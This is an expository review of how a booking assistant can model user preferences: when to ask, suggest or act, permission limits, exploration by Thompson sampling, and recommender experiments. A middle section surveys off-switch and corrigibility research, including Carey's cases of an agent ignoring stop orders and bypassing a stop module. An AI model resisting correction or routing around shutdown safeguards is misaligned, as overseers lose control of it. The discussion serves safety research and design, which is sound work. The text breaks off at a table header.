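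Suppose the assistant can add a line to the trip summary saying that the hotel next to the venue has rooms. A user who doesn't care loses 0.5 by reading it. A user who does care gains only 7.5, because they still have to make the booking themselves. On these figures, a suggestion is best when the assistant is between about 6% and 50% confident that the user cares, a question is best between 50% and 95%, and a booking is best above that. This order can change. If the user can approve a finished draft as quickly as they could answer a question, drafting may be better than asking at every level of confidence. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against treating ask, assist and act as a scale of rising autonomy. Whether to suggest things outside the user's known preferences also depends on exploratory appetite, which the next section covers.

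Waiting has value in this model because the agent can still act later, perhaps with better information. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user will settle the hotel question unprompted within two days, for instance by forwarding the organiser's hotel list, and that the delay costs 0.5 in higher prices. Waiting and then asking if necessary is worth 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 6.0 − 0.5 = 6.4, slightly more than the 6.0 from asking now. An agent that considers only how likely the user is to want the hotel would overlook the value of waiting.

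Timing matters for offers too. Horvitz recorded how long users spent on an email before opening the calendar and found that the time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used such a curve to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

### Making mistakes reversible

An agent can often reduce the loss from a mistake more easily than it can increase its own confidence. Suppose a correct hotel booking is worth 10 and a wrong one loses 30. A refundable rate reduces that loss to 2, but adds 0.5 to the price whether or not the booking is correct. At 75% confidence, the refundable booking has an expected value of 0.75 × 9.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 6.5, which is higher than the value of asking first. The agent can then reasonably book without being any surer of the user's preference.

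LookOut had several features of this kind. If it couldn't work out the date of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, which helped the user without committing to a day. If the user was too busy to answer an offer of help, the offer disappeared after a while. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) draw a similar lesson from research on employees who act on their own initiative. Initiative tends to work in the parts of a job where people can correct missteps, and to cause trouble where strict rules and accountability apply.

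But a refundable booking can be reversed only if somebody notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline. If the user catches just half of the wrong bookings in time, the average mistake costs 16 plus the 0.5 premium, and the refundable booking is worth only 3.0, so the agent should ask instead. It could also make mistakes easier to catch by telling the user what it has booked and when free cancellation ends.

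### Why provenance matters at equal confidence

Suppose an agent is 96% confident in each of two entries, one the user stated last month and one it inferred from behaviour. For a single booking, asking about either is worth 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, less than the 1.5 penalty for asking, so the agent should act on both. This calculation leaves out three things that depend on how the agent learned each entry.

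The answer to a question can improve later decisions as well as this one. If the only doubt about a stated preference is whether this trip is an exception, the answer helps only with this trip. But an inferred preference may not exist at all, in which case every later booking would repeat the mistake. Asking could then be worth up to 6 over five trips, though less if the user would have complained about the first wrong booking anyway.

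A thinly supported estimate is also more likely to come from a wrong model. Two hotel bookings might reflect the organiser's choice or the nearby station. If there is a 10% chance of such an error, and an entry affected by one is right only half the time, the probability that the entry is right is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 91%, which is low enough to justify asking. Strictly, a Bayesian agent should have included this doubt in its confidence from the start, so the two entries were never equal. But an agent has no easy way to put a number on errors it hasn't thought of, so it can use provenance as a rough guide to how large they might be.

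The third difference is authority. A user who says "always book me an aisle seat" has given an instruction, and if they later wish they had a window seat, the agent still did what they asked. An agent that inferred the preference acted only on its own guess. But not every explicit preference gives the agent this authority. "I like aisle seats" is good evidence of the user's taste, but it doesn't permit the agent to pay £40 extra for one.

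### Permission as a limit on action

Tang and colleagues separate an agent's probabilistic belief about what the user wants from a *permission ledger*, which records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. The belief changes with every piece of evidence, but the ledger changes only when the system verifies that the user has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it. The agent may estimate that the user would probably agree to something, but it never treats that estimate as agreement.

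At each step, the agent first removes every action that the ledger doesn't permit or whose chance of a severe loss exceeds a set limit. It then compares the expected benefits of the remaining actions. Staying silent is always permitted, and asking for permission can be allowed even when acting is not.

Tang and colleagues' rule removes unauthorised actions from the agent's options, so no expected benefit is large enough to justify one. Suppose the assistant becomes 99% confident that the traveller would rather fly business class, but the employer has authorised only economy. The assistant can tell the traveller how to request an upgrade, but it can't buy one. The alternative would be to subtract a penalty for acting without permission. If the penalty were 50, an agent that expected a benefit of 60 would go ahead, and an agent that overestimates benefits would do so often.

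The limit on severe losses applies even to permitted actions. If the agent may accept no more than a 0.1% chance of losing over £1,000, it cannot buy a non-refundable £1,500 package when it is only 99% confident that the user wants it, however large the average benefit.

An agent's confidence in a preference, such as for an aisle seat, fades gradually, but an authorisation that ended in June is no longer valid at all in July.

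With this design, the agent will sometimes let a good option lapse because the user is on a plane and can't approve it. Narrow permissions also lead to more requests, which interrupt the user. Tang and colleagues offer a framework but report no experiment that weighs these drawbacks. A later section covers tests of agents that choose between asking and acting.

### The off-switch game

The formula for the value of asking also appears in an argument that uncertain machines will accept human control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. The robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know U, the plan's value to them. The human knows U, and if the robot waits, they switch it off if U is negative and otherwise let the plan go ahead.

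Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and the best alternative is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is the robot's incentive to wait, and it equals the value of asking. It is 7.5 for the hotel at 75% confidence, and positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine with an appropriate level of uncertainty about its objectives has a reason to let people correct it. On this account, obedience doesn't need a separate rule because it follows from the goal of helping combined with uncertainty about how to help.

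The result assumes that waiting does not reduce utility. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier work showed this assumption to be necessary. In the trip example, a question reduces utility by 1.5, and the agent stops asking once it is 95% confident. That is convenient for meal orders, but a stop button should work even when the agent is confident.

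The human also has to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × q

where s is how steeply the human's chance of approving the plan rises with its value, and q is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive, while an erratic human or a plan that looks clearly good or bad weakens it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns from what the human communicates: if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

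The same thing can happen with a meal order. Suppose users give the wrong answer one time in ten. An agent that is 98% confident the user wants the vegetarian meal asks whether to order it, and the user says no. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to 84%. That is still above the 75% threshold, so an agent that treats the answer purely as evidence will order the meal the user just refused. With a permission ledger, a "no" withdraws permission and the agent can't place the order. If it suspects the user answered by mistake, it can ask again.

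Finally, the user has to know enough. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an agent has code that will delete files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
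| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs the older code immediately and waits only with the newer code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. So the agent's best policy is sometimes to act without approval, even when the user is perfectly rational, because the user doesn't know which code the agent has.

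The example depends on the agent being unable to tell the user what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. But they also found cases in which giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, made the best possible agent defer less. A booking assistant can usually say what it knows, so its question should include the relevant facts, such as "the hotel by the venue is above a nightclub".

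*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this kind never keeps running when an attentive human would have shut it down. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed. Another is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, a condition that everyday users would often break.

### Too little doubt and too much

Uncertainty can make an agent easier to correct, but too much makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less helpful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off.

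In the trip example, overconfidence does much more harm than underconfidence. An agent that treats its 98% entry as 90% asks an unnecessary question and loses 0.9, while one that treats its 75% entry as 96% books without asking and loses 6.0 on average. If a mistake loses only 2, the overconfident agent's error makes no difference, since acting was the right choice anyway. Designers should therefore worry most about overconfidence where mistakes are serious, and it makes sense for agents to lean towards asking in those cases.

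### When the agent is wrongly certain

The argument that uncertain agents defer doesn't protect against an agent that is certain and wrong. Suppose an agent is 97% confident in each of a hundred entries, but only 70 are right. It calculates that acting is worth 8.8 per booking and asking 8.2, so it acts. Acting actually loses 2 per booking on average, while asking would have gained 5.5. The agent also never receives the answers that would have exposed the error. An agent that counts its own notes as new evidence can get into this position by itself, because it stops asking once its confidence passes 95%.

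*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) models a robot that receives orders from an imperfect human, infers the human's preferences from them, and then does what it judges best. With a correct model of those preferences, the robot does at least as well as one that follows every order. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. When its model lacked some of the features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more, and it still outperformed one that followed every order.

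Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which the agent ignores an order to stop. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In one case, a course of action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One agent in ten has a sign error in its code and values the −50 outcome at +54. Telling this agent more about the human's situation doesn't help, because it misinterprets the information. In 5% of games, it ignores the order to stop and the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, more than the human can make up in the other games, where they gain at most 2.

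Carey argues that the off-switch result holds only if the agent's starting beliefs and its model of what people value contain no serious errors, but an off switch is meant for cases where they do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being about whether deference that depends on uncertainty is desirable or a flaw.

### Replies to the objection

Milli and colleagues suggest giving the agent a richer model than it seems to need, since extra features made their robot more obedient with little downside. They also propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have chosen the same action. A model with the right features nearly always passes this check. If the robot's model often fails, it is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In simulations with a trial of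 ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Carey answers that the check fails if the agent can't tell two actions apart. For example, an assistant's records might list both refundable and non-refundable fares as "economy". If the traveller always buys refundable tickets, the assistant can predict "economy" every time, pass its trial with a perfect score, and then start buying non-refundable ones. Kaur and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can have well-calibrated confidence within a description of the task that omits something important.

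Carey proposes a small, separately verified piece of software that carries out a stop command whatever the rest of the system has concluded. In the game with the sign error, this lets the human secure an average gain of 0.9. The safeguard works only if the agent can't bypass it. When Carey gave the faulty agent a route that avoided the point where the stop command applied, the agent took that route and the losses returned.

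Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into the agent's goals instead. ("Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown.) The agent has five goals in strict order: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on a higher goal. Nayebi proves that in the one-step version, the agent always waits for the human, however confident it is. If the agent learns its goals imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

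This answers the objection about false certainty more directly than the trial period does, because the agent's confidence about the user no longer affects whether it defers. But the proof that the human benefits on average assumes that the human reliably stops harmful actions. An assistant that followed the one-step rule literally would also ask before every booking, which defeats the purpose of having an assistant. A more workable version would put deference first for stop commands and actions the user can't undo. For routine, reversible choices, the agent would ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption.

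The agent can protect those routine choices with less loss by occasionally asking even when it is confident. Milli and colleagues describe a robot that mixes its own judgement with plain obedience, and they let the share of obedience shrink to zero over time, but a designer could keep it above zero. At 98% confidence an unnecessary question loses 0.9, so asking on one confident booking in twenty loses less than 0.05 per booking on average. If entries held at 97% confidence are right only 70% of the time, twenty such questions would reveal about six errors where the agent expected fewer than one. The questions have to be specific, though. The traveller with the refundable tickets would answer yes to "economy again?", and only a question that mentioned the refund terms would reveal the mistake.

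## Theory and live tests of offering what the user has not asked for

An agent that always follows its best current estimate corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. If it overrates a hotel, it books the hotel, the user complains and the agent lowers its estimate. It never books a hotel it underrates, so it gets no evidence that could raise the estimate.

Suppose an assistant has booked chain hotels for a traveller's last 40 trips, and 30 of the stays went well. It has never tried a small independent hotel. If it began by treating every success rate as equally likely, it now estimates the chance of a good stay at 31/42, or 74%, for a chain and 50% for an independent, so it books a chain every time. The traveller might enjoy nine independent hotels in ten, but the estimate will stay at 50% because the assistant never books one. For the same reason, if the traveller had four bad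 stays in guesthouses as a student, the assistant will not offer a guesthouse again, even if the traveller's tastes have since changed.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach *greedy*. In one of its examples, three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A greedy algorithm that happens to try the worst option first, and succeeds twice, keeps choosing it. Its estimate for that option settles at 70%, higher than the 50% it assumes for the options it hasn't tried.

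Asking the user doesn't always solve this. People often can't say how much they would like something they have never had, so the agent sometimes has to offer it to find out.

### Thompson sampling step by step

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, is a simple rule for deciding when to try the less familiar option:

1. For each option, keep a probability distribution over its success rate.
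2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Choose the option with the highest draw.
4. See how it turns out, update that option's distribution, and repeat next time.

For outcomes that are simply good or bad, the usual choice is the Beta distribution. Its two parameters here are the number of good outcomes plus one and the number of bad outcomes plus one. The chain hotels have Beta(31, 11), which has a narrow peak around 74%. The independent hotels have Beta(1, 1), which is uniform, so a draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1.

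If the draw for the chain is x, the uniform draw for the independent hotel is higher with probability 1 − x. The average of x is 31/42, so the agent picks the independent hotel 11/42 of the time, or about 26%. For the next trip, that chance rises to 45% after one good stay there and falls to 7% after a bad one.

That 26% is also the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the independent hotel is the better choice. With any number of options, Thompson sampling picks each one as often as it is likely to be the best, so the agent rarely tries options that are very unlikely to be. Russo and colleagues compare three options: one succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Thompson sampling picks them about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. A cruder rule that explores at random a fixed share of the time would try the second option as often as the third,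 although the second has almost no chance of being the best.

Thompson sampling ignores how many occasions remain, which is a problem for an assistant that books only four hotels a year. Trying an independent hotel lowers the chance of a good stay by 24 percentage points. Even if one stay revealed the true success rate of independent hotels, it would raise the chance of a good stay on each later trip by only 3.4 points on average. It would take about seven trips, or nearly two years, to make up for the initial loss. A real stay reveals much less than that, so Thompson sampling is better suited to frequent choices, such as songs and lunches, than to conference hotels.

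Thompson sampling explores less as evidence accumulates. Russo and colleagues advise that an agent should keep exploring if what it is learning about can change. One of their methods reduces the weight of old evidence a little at each step, so the distribution for an option that goes untried gradually returns to where it started. The student's four bad guesthouse stays give Beta(1, 5), and the agent would choose a guesthouse over a chain on only 0.2% of trips. If the weight of that evidence halves every two years, and regular bookings keep the chain's distribution where it is, the guesthouse share rises to 2% after two years and 7% after four.

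### Learning about the user and pleasing the user

Thompson sampling explores because the agent is uncertain. A user may also want something new because they enjoy novelty, which is what exploratory appetite refers to. One reason can favour exploring when the other does not. An agent may know almost nothing about a traveller who wants no surprises. Another traveller may want to go somewhere else tonight even though the agent is certain that they love two particular restaurants.

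One way to separate the two reasons is to ask whether an offer would still be worth making if the agent could learn nothing from the result. If so, the user values the novelty itself, and the agent should include that in the option's value. Suppose the novelty of an unfamiliar hotel is worth an extra 0.25 good stays to a traveller. The independent hotel is then worth 0.75 against 0.74 for the chain, so even a greedy agent should book it. The bonus shrinks once the hotel is familiar.

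*What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study of people who use recommender systems, describes serendipity as coming across content without looking for it and finding the experience fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. One variety is "taste-broadening" serendipity. An unfamiliar item does not necessarily produce this experience. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that items chosen for exploration frequently don't match the user's interests, which is why designers have regarded exploration as a risk to satisfaction.

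### Exploratory appetite as a preference entry

The preference model should store a user's appetite for novelty like any other preference, with its source, age and scope. Someone may want new restaurants but not new airlines. The simplest way to use this entry is to limit how often the agent may explore. The agent uses Thompson sampling for the permitted share of choices and follows its best estimate for the rest. Thompson sampling picks the independent hotel 26% of the time, so if the traveller is open to novelty on half of hotel bookings, the agent picks that hotel on 13% of trips. The table applies the same figures to three kinds of choice.

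| Choice | Evidence about appetite | Occasions open to exploration | Untried option picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | "Surprise me", stated last week | All | 26% |
| Hotels | Inferred from a few unusual bookings two years ago | Half | 13% |
| Airlines | "Always the same airline", stated last year | None | 0% |

This limit can only reduce exploration. The agent also needs the novelty bonus to serve the diner who wants a change from two favourite restaurants, because Thompson sampling stops experimenting once the agent is sure of the diner's preferences.

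An agent can also get stuck on a wrong estimate of a user's appetite for novelty. If it assumes the user dislikes novelty and never offers any, it will never discover its mistake. If it suggests an unfamiliar hotel and the user declines, the user may dislike surprises in general or just that hotel. Asking directly ("Would you like to hear about places you haven't tried?") is probably better than experimenting here, because people know something about how much they like surprises.

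A shopper's appetite for variety can change within hours. In *Quantifying Exploration Preference for E-Commerce Recommendation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 799 moderately active shoppers on Etsy, an online marketplace for unusual goods, who averaged 164 interactions each over six months. They represented each product as a point, with similar products close together, and measured how widely each shopper's most recent items were spread. A series of similar sewing patterns had a spread of 0.17, while a mix of kitchen items and notebooks had a spread of 0.51.

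Shoppers narrowed their browsing just before a purchase, as people do when comparing alternatives, and widened it afterwards. They also browsed more widely at the start of a new session, but only briefly. The pattern differed by category too, with jewellery and wedding items tending to follow similar items. When Zhang and colleagues gave a standard recommender a measure of whether the variety of items browsed was growing or shrinking, it predicted the next item more accurately on three datasets.

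The variety of items a shopper browses is still only an indirect sign of their appetite for novelty. Someone who looks at ten similar rings may be about to buy one, and may be open to novelty next week. What a shopper looks at also depends on what the site displays. An agent could reasonably use browsing variety to decide when to make a suggestion, but recording "dislikes novelty" in its preference model would be inferring too much.

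### Choices that the agent should not experiment with

The version of Thompson sampling above treats all bad outcomes as equal. Suppose a good stay is worth 10. If a bad stay loses 2, because the traveller can cancel and move, the expected value of booking the independent hotel is 2.9 lower than that of booking the chain. If a bad stay loses 30, it is 9.5 lower. In both cases the agent learns from only one stay.

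As a safeguard, Russo and colleagues suggest considering only actions whose expected reward is above a set floor. With a floor of 60%, the agent could not book the untried hotel, estimated at 50%. If the traveller then enjoyed similar hotels, that estimate might rise above the floor.

A floor on the average doesn't rule out rare disasters. An unfamiliar restaurant might please nine diners in ten and serve the tenth something they are allergic to. The agent should therefore first remove any option that the user hasn't authorised or that carries too high a chance of severe loss, as in Tang and colleagues' framework, and explore only among the rest. Non-refundable tickets, medical choices and messages sent in the user's name would rarely remain. With many of the remaining options, the agent can explore by suggestion, for example by adding the independent hotel to the list without changing the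 booking. The traveller may learn something from the suggestion and can ignore it with very little loss.

### How much novelty is enough

In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point at which more novelty stops helping a user. They used existing records of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people and 19 million music plays by 1,000 people. Four standard recommenders produced lists from each person's earlier history. They grouped the lists by how evenly they were spread across categories, then checked how often a list contained the item the person chose next.

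On the music data, one recommender's hit rate fell steadily as its lists became more varied, while another's rose at first and then levelled off. The curves were flatter on the film data. The gains tended to stop earlier for people with short histories, so Ayiku and colleagues conclude that giving everyone the same level of novelty puts some users at a disadvantage.

The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. Nobody in the records saw the lists, so the study could not observe whether anyone enjoyed surprises or tired of them. A hit means the recommender predicted what someone chose without its help, and a more varied list may well score fewer hits. The result for short histories has a further problem. Ayiku and colleagues treat a user as saturated at the first increase in variety that brings no gain, and with only a few data points such an increase will often appear by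 chance. People with short histories may have less appetite for novelty, or the recommenders may have had too little data on them.

### Live tests of exploration

Tests on live platforms are stronger evidence because they change what people see and compare the results. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports several such tests on a Google platform with billions of users. The first method only spread the recommendations out more. This increased variety but did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and a stronger setting made the results slightly worse.

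In training, their second method counted a user's engagement with an item four times if the user had not touched its topic in the past seven days. It gave no credit for unfamiliar items that the user ignored. In tests on past data, the ranking became about 10% less accurate by the usual measure, while the share of recommended items that were both on a new topic and welcome rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. In a six-week live test, the enjoyment measure and the number of days people came back both rose significantly.

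Chen and colleagues also tried defining novelty by an item's provider instead of its topic. In tests on past data, this produced more welcome surprises from new providers, but it had no effect on enjoyment in the live test. The scope of a user's taste for novelty evidently matters within a single product too. For example, an assistant might find that a traveller likes new cuisines but is indifferent to new branches of a familiar one.

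*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) came closest to separating the two reasons for exploring. The researchers ran a four-week test on Facebook Watch, a video service, where Thompson sampling chose creators each user had not interacted with before. Videos from these creators made up about 6% of what users in the exploring groups saw. The researchers separately varied whether users saw the exploratory videos and whether the recommender trained on data from exploration. They also counted "strong connections", meaning repeated engagement with one creator within a set period. The table gives the changes relative to users who had neither exploratory videos nor a recommender trained on data from exploration.

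| Exploratory videos shown | Recommender trained on exploration data | Engagement | Strong connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

Showing people videos the system was less sure about lowered their engagement, and learning from the results raised engagement by about half as much. The gain, shown in the second row, went to people who had seen none of the exploratory videos. A platform can spread the losses from experiments over billions of users and share what it learns among them. A personal assistant that keeps one traveller's data private has to make up for its experiments by improving that traveller's later trips.

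Ordinary tests can miss such benefits. If the exploring group and the comparison group share a recommender and a pool of content, whatever exploration uncovers improves the service for both groups, and the difference between them disappears. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), at Google, report that regular tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement. They designed experiments to measure exploration's effect on the content pool, and used real-world experiments to connect growth of the pool to people's long-term experience.

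These tests were all on recommendation platforms, where an unwelcome item usually does little harm. They give good reason to think some exploration helps people find things they go on to use, but they can't show how often an assistant should book an unfamiliar hotel. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mahajan and colleagues set the amount of exploration by asking people how much novelty they wanted, so their results don't show how much it would help to let each person choose.

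### What clicks and return visits show about welfare

A click shows that something looked appealing at the moment of choice. A return visit is somewhat better evidence of a good experience, because a person who felt let down has had time to stay away. Chen and colleagues measure long-term experience by return visits and by whether casual users become frequent ones. In a randomised test, a difference in return visits is good evidence that the change in recommendations caused people to come back more. It doesn't establish that they were better off, since people also return out of habit or because they haven't yet found what they wanted.

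A better booking assistant can even score lower on this measure. One that finds the right hotel in a minute will record fewer clicks and shorter visits than one that sends the traveller through twenty listings. Better evidence would come from asking travellers after the trip whether they were glad of the suggestion, and from seeing whether they choose the same kind of hotel again unprompted.

Average results can also hide differences between users. A result of "no significant change" could mean that novelty had no effect, or that it delighted half the users and annoyed the other half. In the second case, a single setting would be wrong for nearly everyone.

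### When offers change the preference

What the agent offers can change the user's tastes, which have so far been treated as changing only for other reasons. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, cite earlier evidence that this happens with recommender systems and analyse a model of it. (The "agents" in the title are the people receiving the recommendations.) In each round the recommender shows a short menu, and the person picks one item with a probability proportional to its current score. The scores depend on the person's memory, the mix of their past choices with recent ones weighted more heavily.

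Suppose a diner scores three cuisines, Thai, Italian and Ethiopian, and each score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times that cuisine's share of the diner's memory. If the shares start out equal, the diner picks Ethiopian over Thai half the time. If the assistant then offers only Thai and Italian until the memory of Ethiopian food fades away and the other two split the memory evenly, Ethiopian scores 0.2 and Thai scores 0.6. When the assistant next offers those two together, the diner picks Thai 75% of the time.

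The assistant would be right to predict Thai with 75% confidence. The diner really has come to prefer Thai, unlike in the case where an agent mistakes its own default bookings for a preference. Checking the assistant's predictions against the diner's choices would show perfect calibration, but would not reveal that the assistant's menus had produced that taste.

Agarwal and Brown's main results concern how far a recommender can steer a person. They measure success by the recommender's reward, which could be sales or advertising revenue. They give an algorithm whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed mix of choices, out of nearly all possible mixes, if liking grows roughly in proportion to familiarity and the person's memory is long but still short compared with the whole interaction. If memory is short and liking can depend on past choices in more arbitrary ways, they prove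 that steering can be prohibitively slow to learn, even when the rewards never change. These theorems are about a model that is not based on user data, but the favourable assumptions reflect people's common tendencies to give more weight to recent experience and to like what they know.

In the same model, exploration can also change the preference it is meant to measure. Each time the diner picks Ethiopian food, its score rises, so a liking that appears after ten offers may be partly the result of the offers. An assistant can partly account for this by recording which options it showed with each choice and giving extra weight to choices the user made elsewhere. It could also occasionally vary its menus at random to see how much a preference depends on what it has shown.

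Records can't show whether the user welcomed the change. The people who described serendipity that broadened their tastes were glad of it, and a diner who says "I'd like to eat more adventurously" has asked for their tastes to change. Later satisfaction alone is a poor test, because users might report being just as satisfied if the assistant had steered them towards whatever was easiest to supply. What the user said they wanted before the offers began is better evidence, which is a good reason to ask early how much they want to try new things and to record the answer with its date.

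## Studies of people's stated, inferred and older preferences

An agent can record a user's stated preference and its date, but the same user might have answered differently an hour later. Researchers have measured this inconsistency mostly with films, because a huge number of film ratings already exist and people can rate a film again in seconds.

### Rating the same film twice

*Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) describes a test on Moviepilot, a commercial film recommendation site. Over a few weeks in April and May 2011, 306 users each re-rated at least 20 films on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. This produced 6,299 pairs of old and new scores for 2,329 films.

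They write each rating as μ + ε, where μ is the average of the scores the person would give that film on many occasions and ε is the error on this occasion, which averages zero. A recommender that knew every μ exactly would still miss each rating by ε, so its *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, couldn't fall below the square root of the average variance of ε. Recommender researchers call this limit the *magic barrier*. No algorithm can beat it, however much data it has, and a model that seems to do so has probably fit the noise in one set of answers.

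Noise in a person's ratings limits how accurately even a perfect model can predict them. Two ratings of the same film by the same person typically differ by more than this limit, because both contain noise. If a viewer's ratings typically fall 0.5 points from their average, a perfect model misses by 0.5, but two of the viewer's own ratings differ by about √2 × 0.5 = 0.71, assuming the errors are independent and equally large. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), a patent application, draws on an earlier study by three of its inventors, which found a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.56 to 0.82 between people's repeated film ratings. Under the same assumption, a perfect model would have an RMSE of about 0.4 to 0.6 against those ratings.

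Said and Bellogín's procedure probably sets the limit too low. It uses the squared distance of each score from the pair's average, and with only two scores per film this gives half the true variance on average. Correcting this would raise the limit by about 40%. On the other hand, the first rating in each pair could be of any age, so some of the differences may be real changes of taste, which Said and Bellogín count as noise along with mood, social influence and inconsistent use of the scale.

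The same limit applies to a person who has to predict someone else's answer, such as a relative who decides on treatment for a patient who can't speak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient's answer to a yes-or-no question about a treatment matches their settled wish nine times in ten. If asked twice, the patient would give the same answer 82% of the time. A relative who always knew the settled wish would match a single recorded answer 90% of the time. A relative who matched the recorded answer 70% of the time would be right about the settled wish 75% of the time. If that relative felt 90% sure of the wish, they would be overconfident by 15 points, although comparing their predictions with the recorded answer would suggest 20. The same correction should be made when an agent's predictions are compared with a user's recorded answers.

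*The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) adds that the limit is uncertain, because it would change if the same people rated the same items again. In one comparison of three recommenders, the one that was ideal by construction could still score worst, depending on which round of ratings was treated as correct. Small differences in score between good models may therefore mean nothing, which is a problem for anyone scoring agents against users' answers.

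### Consistent users and answers worth checking

Some people are easier to predict than others, and an agent may be able to identify them without asking any question twice. Said and Bellogín measured how much each user's ratings varied within categories of film, giving more weight to categories in which the user had rated more films. Users whose ratings varied more also tended to be less consistent when they rated a film again. The correlation was about 0.4, whether the categories were genres, plot keywords or intended audiences.

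The tenth of Moviepilot users whose ratings were most consistent within genres had a prediction error of 11.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. The error for all users was 28.6 in a different split of the data. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of noise, because someone who gives every comedy the same score is easy to predict however steady their opinions are, and someone who loves some comedies and hates others may hold both views firmly. Still, an agent could reasonably treat a user's statement as weaker evidence if their earlier statements often conflicted.

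Asking users to rate items again reduces the noise. Amatriain and colleagues' method compares the old rating with the new one. If they match, the system keeps the rating. If they differ slightly, it keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale, because a mild rating does less damage if it is wrong. If they differ a lot, it deletes the original and draws no conclusion. The method never averages the two, so it only stores scores the user gave.

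Because people don't want to rate everything twice, Amatriain and colleagues also tested which ratings to check. Checking extreme ratings improved predictions more than checking middling ones, even though people are less consistent about films they find middling. Extreme ratings have more influence on what the system recommends, and RMSE weights large errors heavily. A booking assistant would probably also gain more from checking strong preferences. "Never put me in a hotel with a shared bathroom" rules out many hotels on every trip, so mishearing it does more harm than wrongly guessing whether the traveller slightly prefers a bath to a shower.

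### Turning viewing counts into confidence

Most evidence about preferences comes from what people do rather than what they say. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) developed a way to use this evidence for a television service that could not ask its viewers anything. They had four weeks of channel-changing records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes.

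For each box and programme they calculated r, the number of times the box had played the programme in full, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing. They then derived two numbers from it. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

c = 1 + α × r

with α set to 40. A programme that the box never played gets a weight of 1, one full showing gets 41, and two get 81. The recommender looks for predictions that make the sum of c × (p − prediction)² as small as possible, plus a penalty that discourages overfitting. A wrong prediction about a programme the viewer watched twice therefore counts 81 times as much as an equally wrong one about a programme the viewer never watched.

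Hu and colleagues separate the two numbers because how often someone watches something is a poor measure of how much they like it. A viewer may watch their favourite film once and a series they only quite like every week. But repeated viewing is less likely to be an accident.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on the following week's viewing, leaving out anything the same box had already played. The recommender ranked all the programmes for each box, and they averaged the positions of the programmes people went on to watch. The top of the list is 0%, and a random ranking would average 50%. The last row of the table adds confidence weights to the method in the row above it.

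| Method | Average position of programmes watched |
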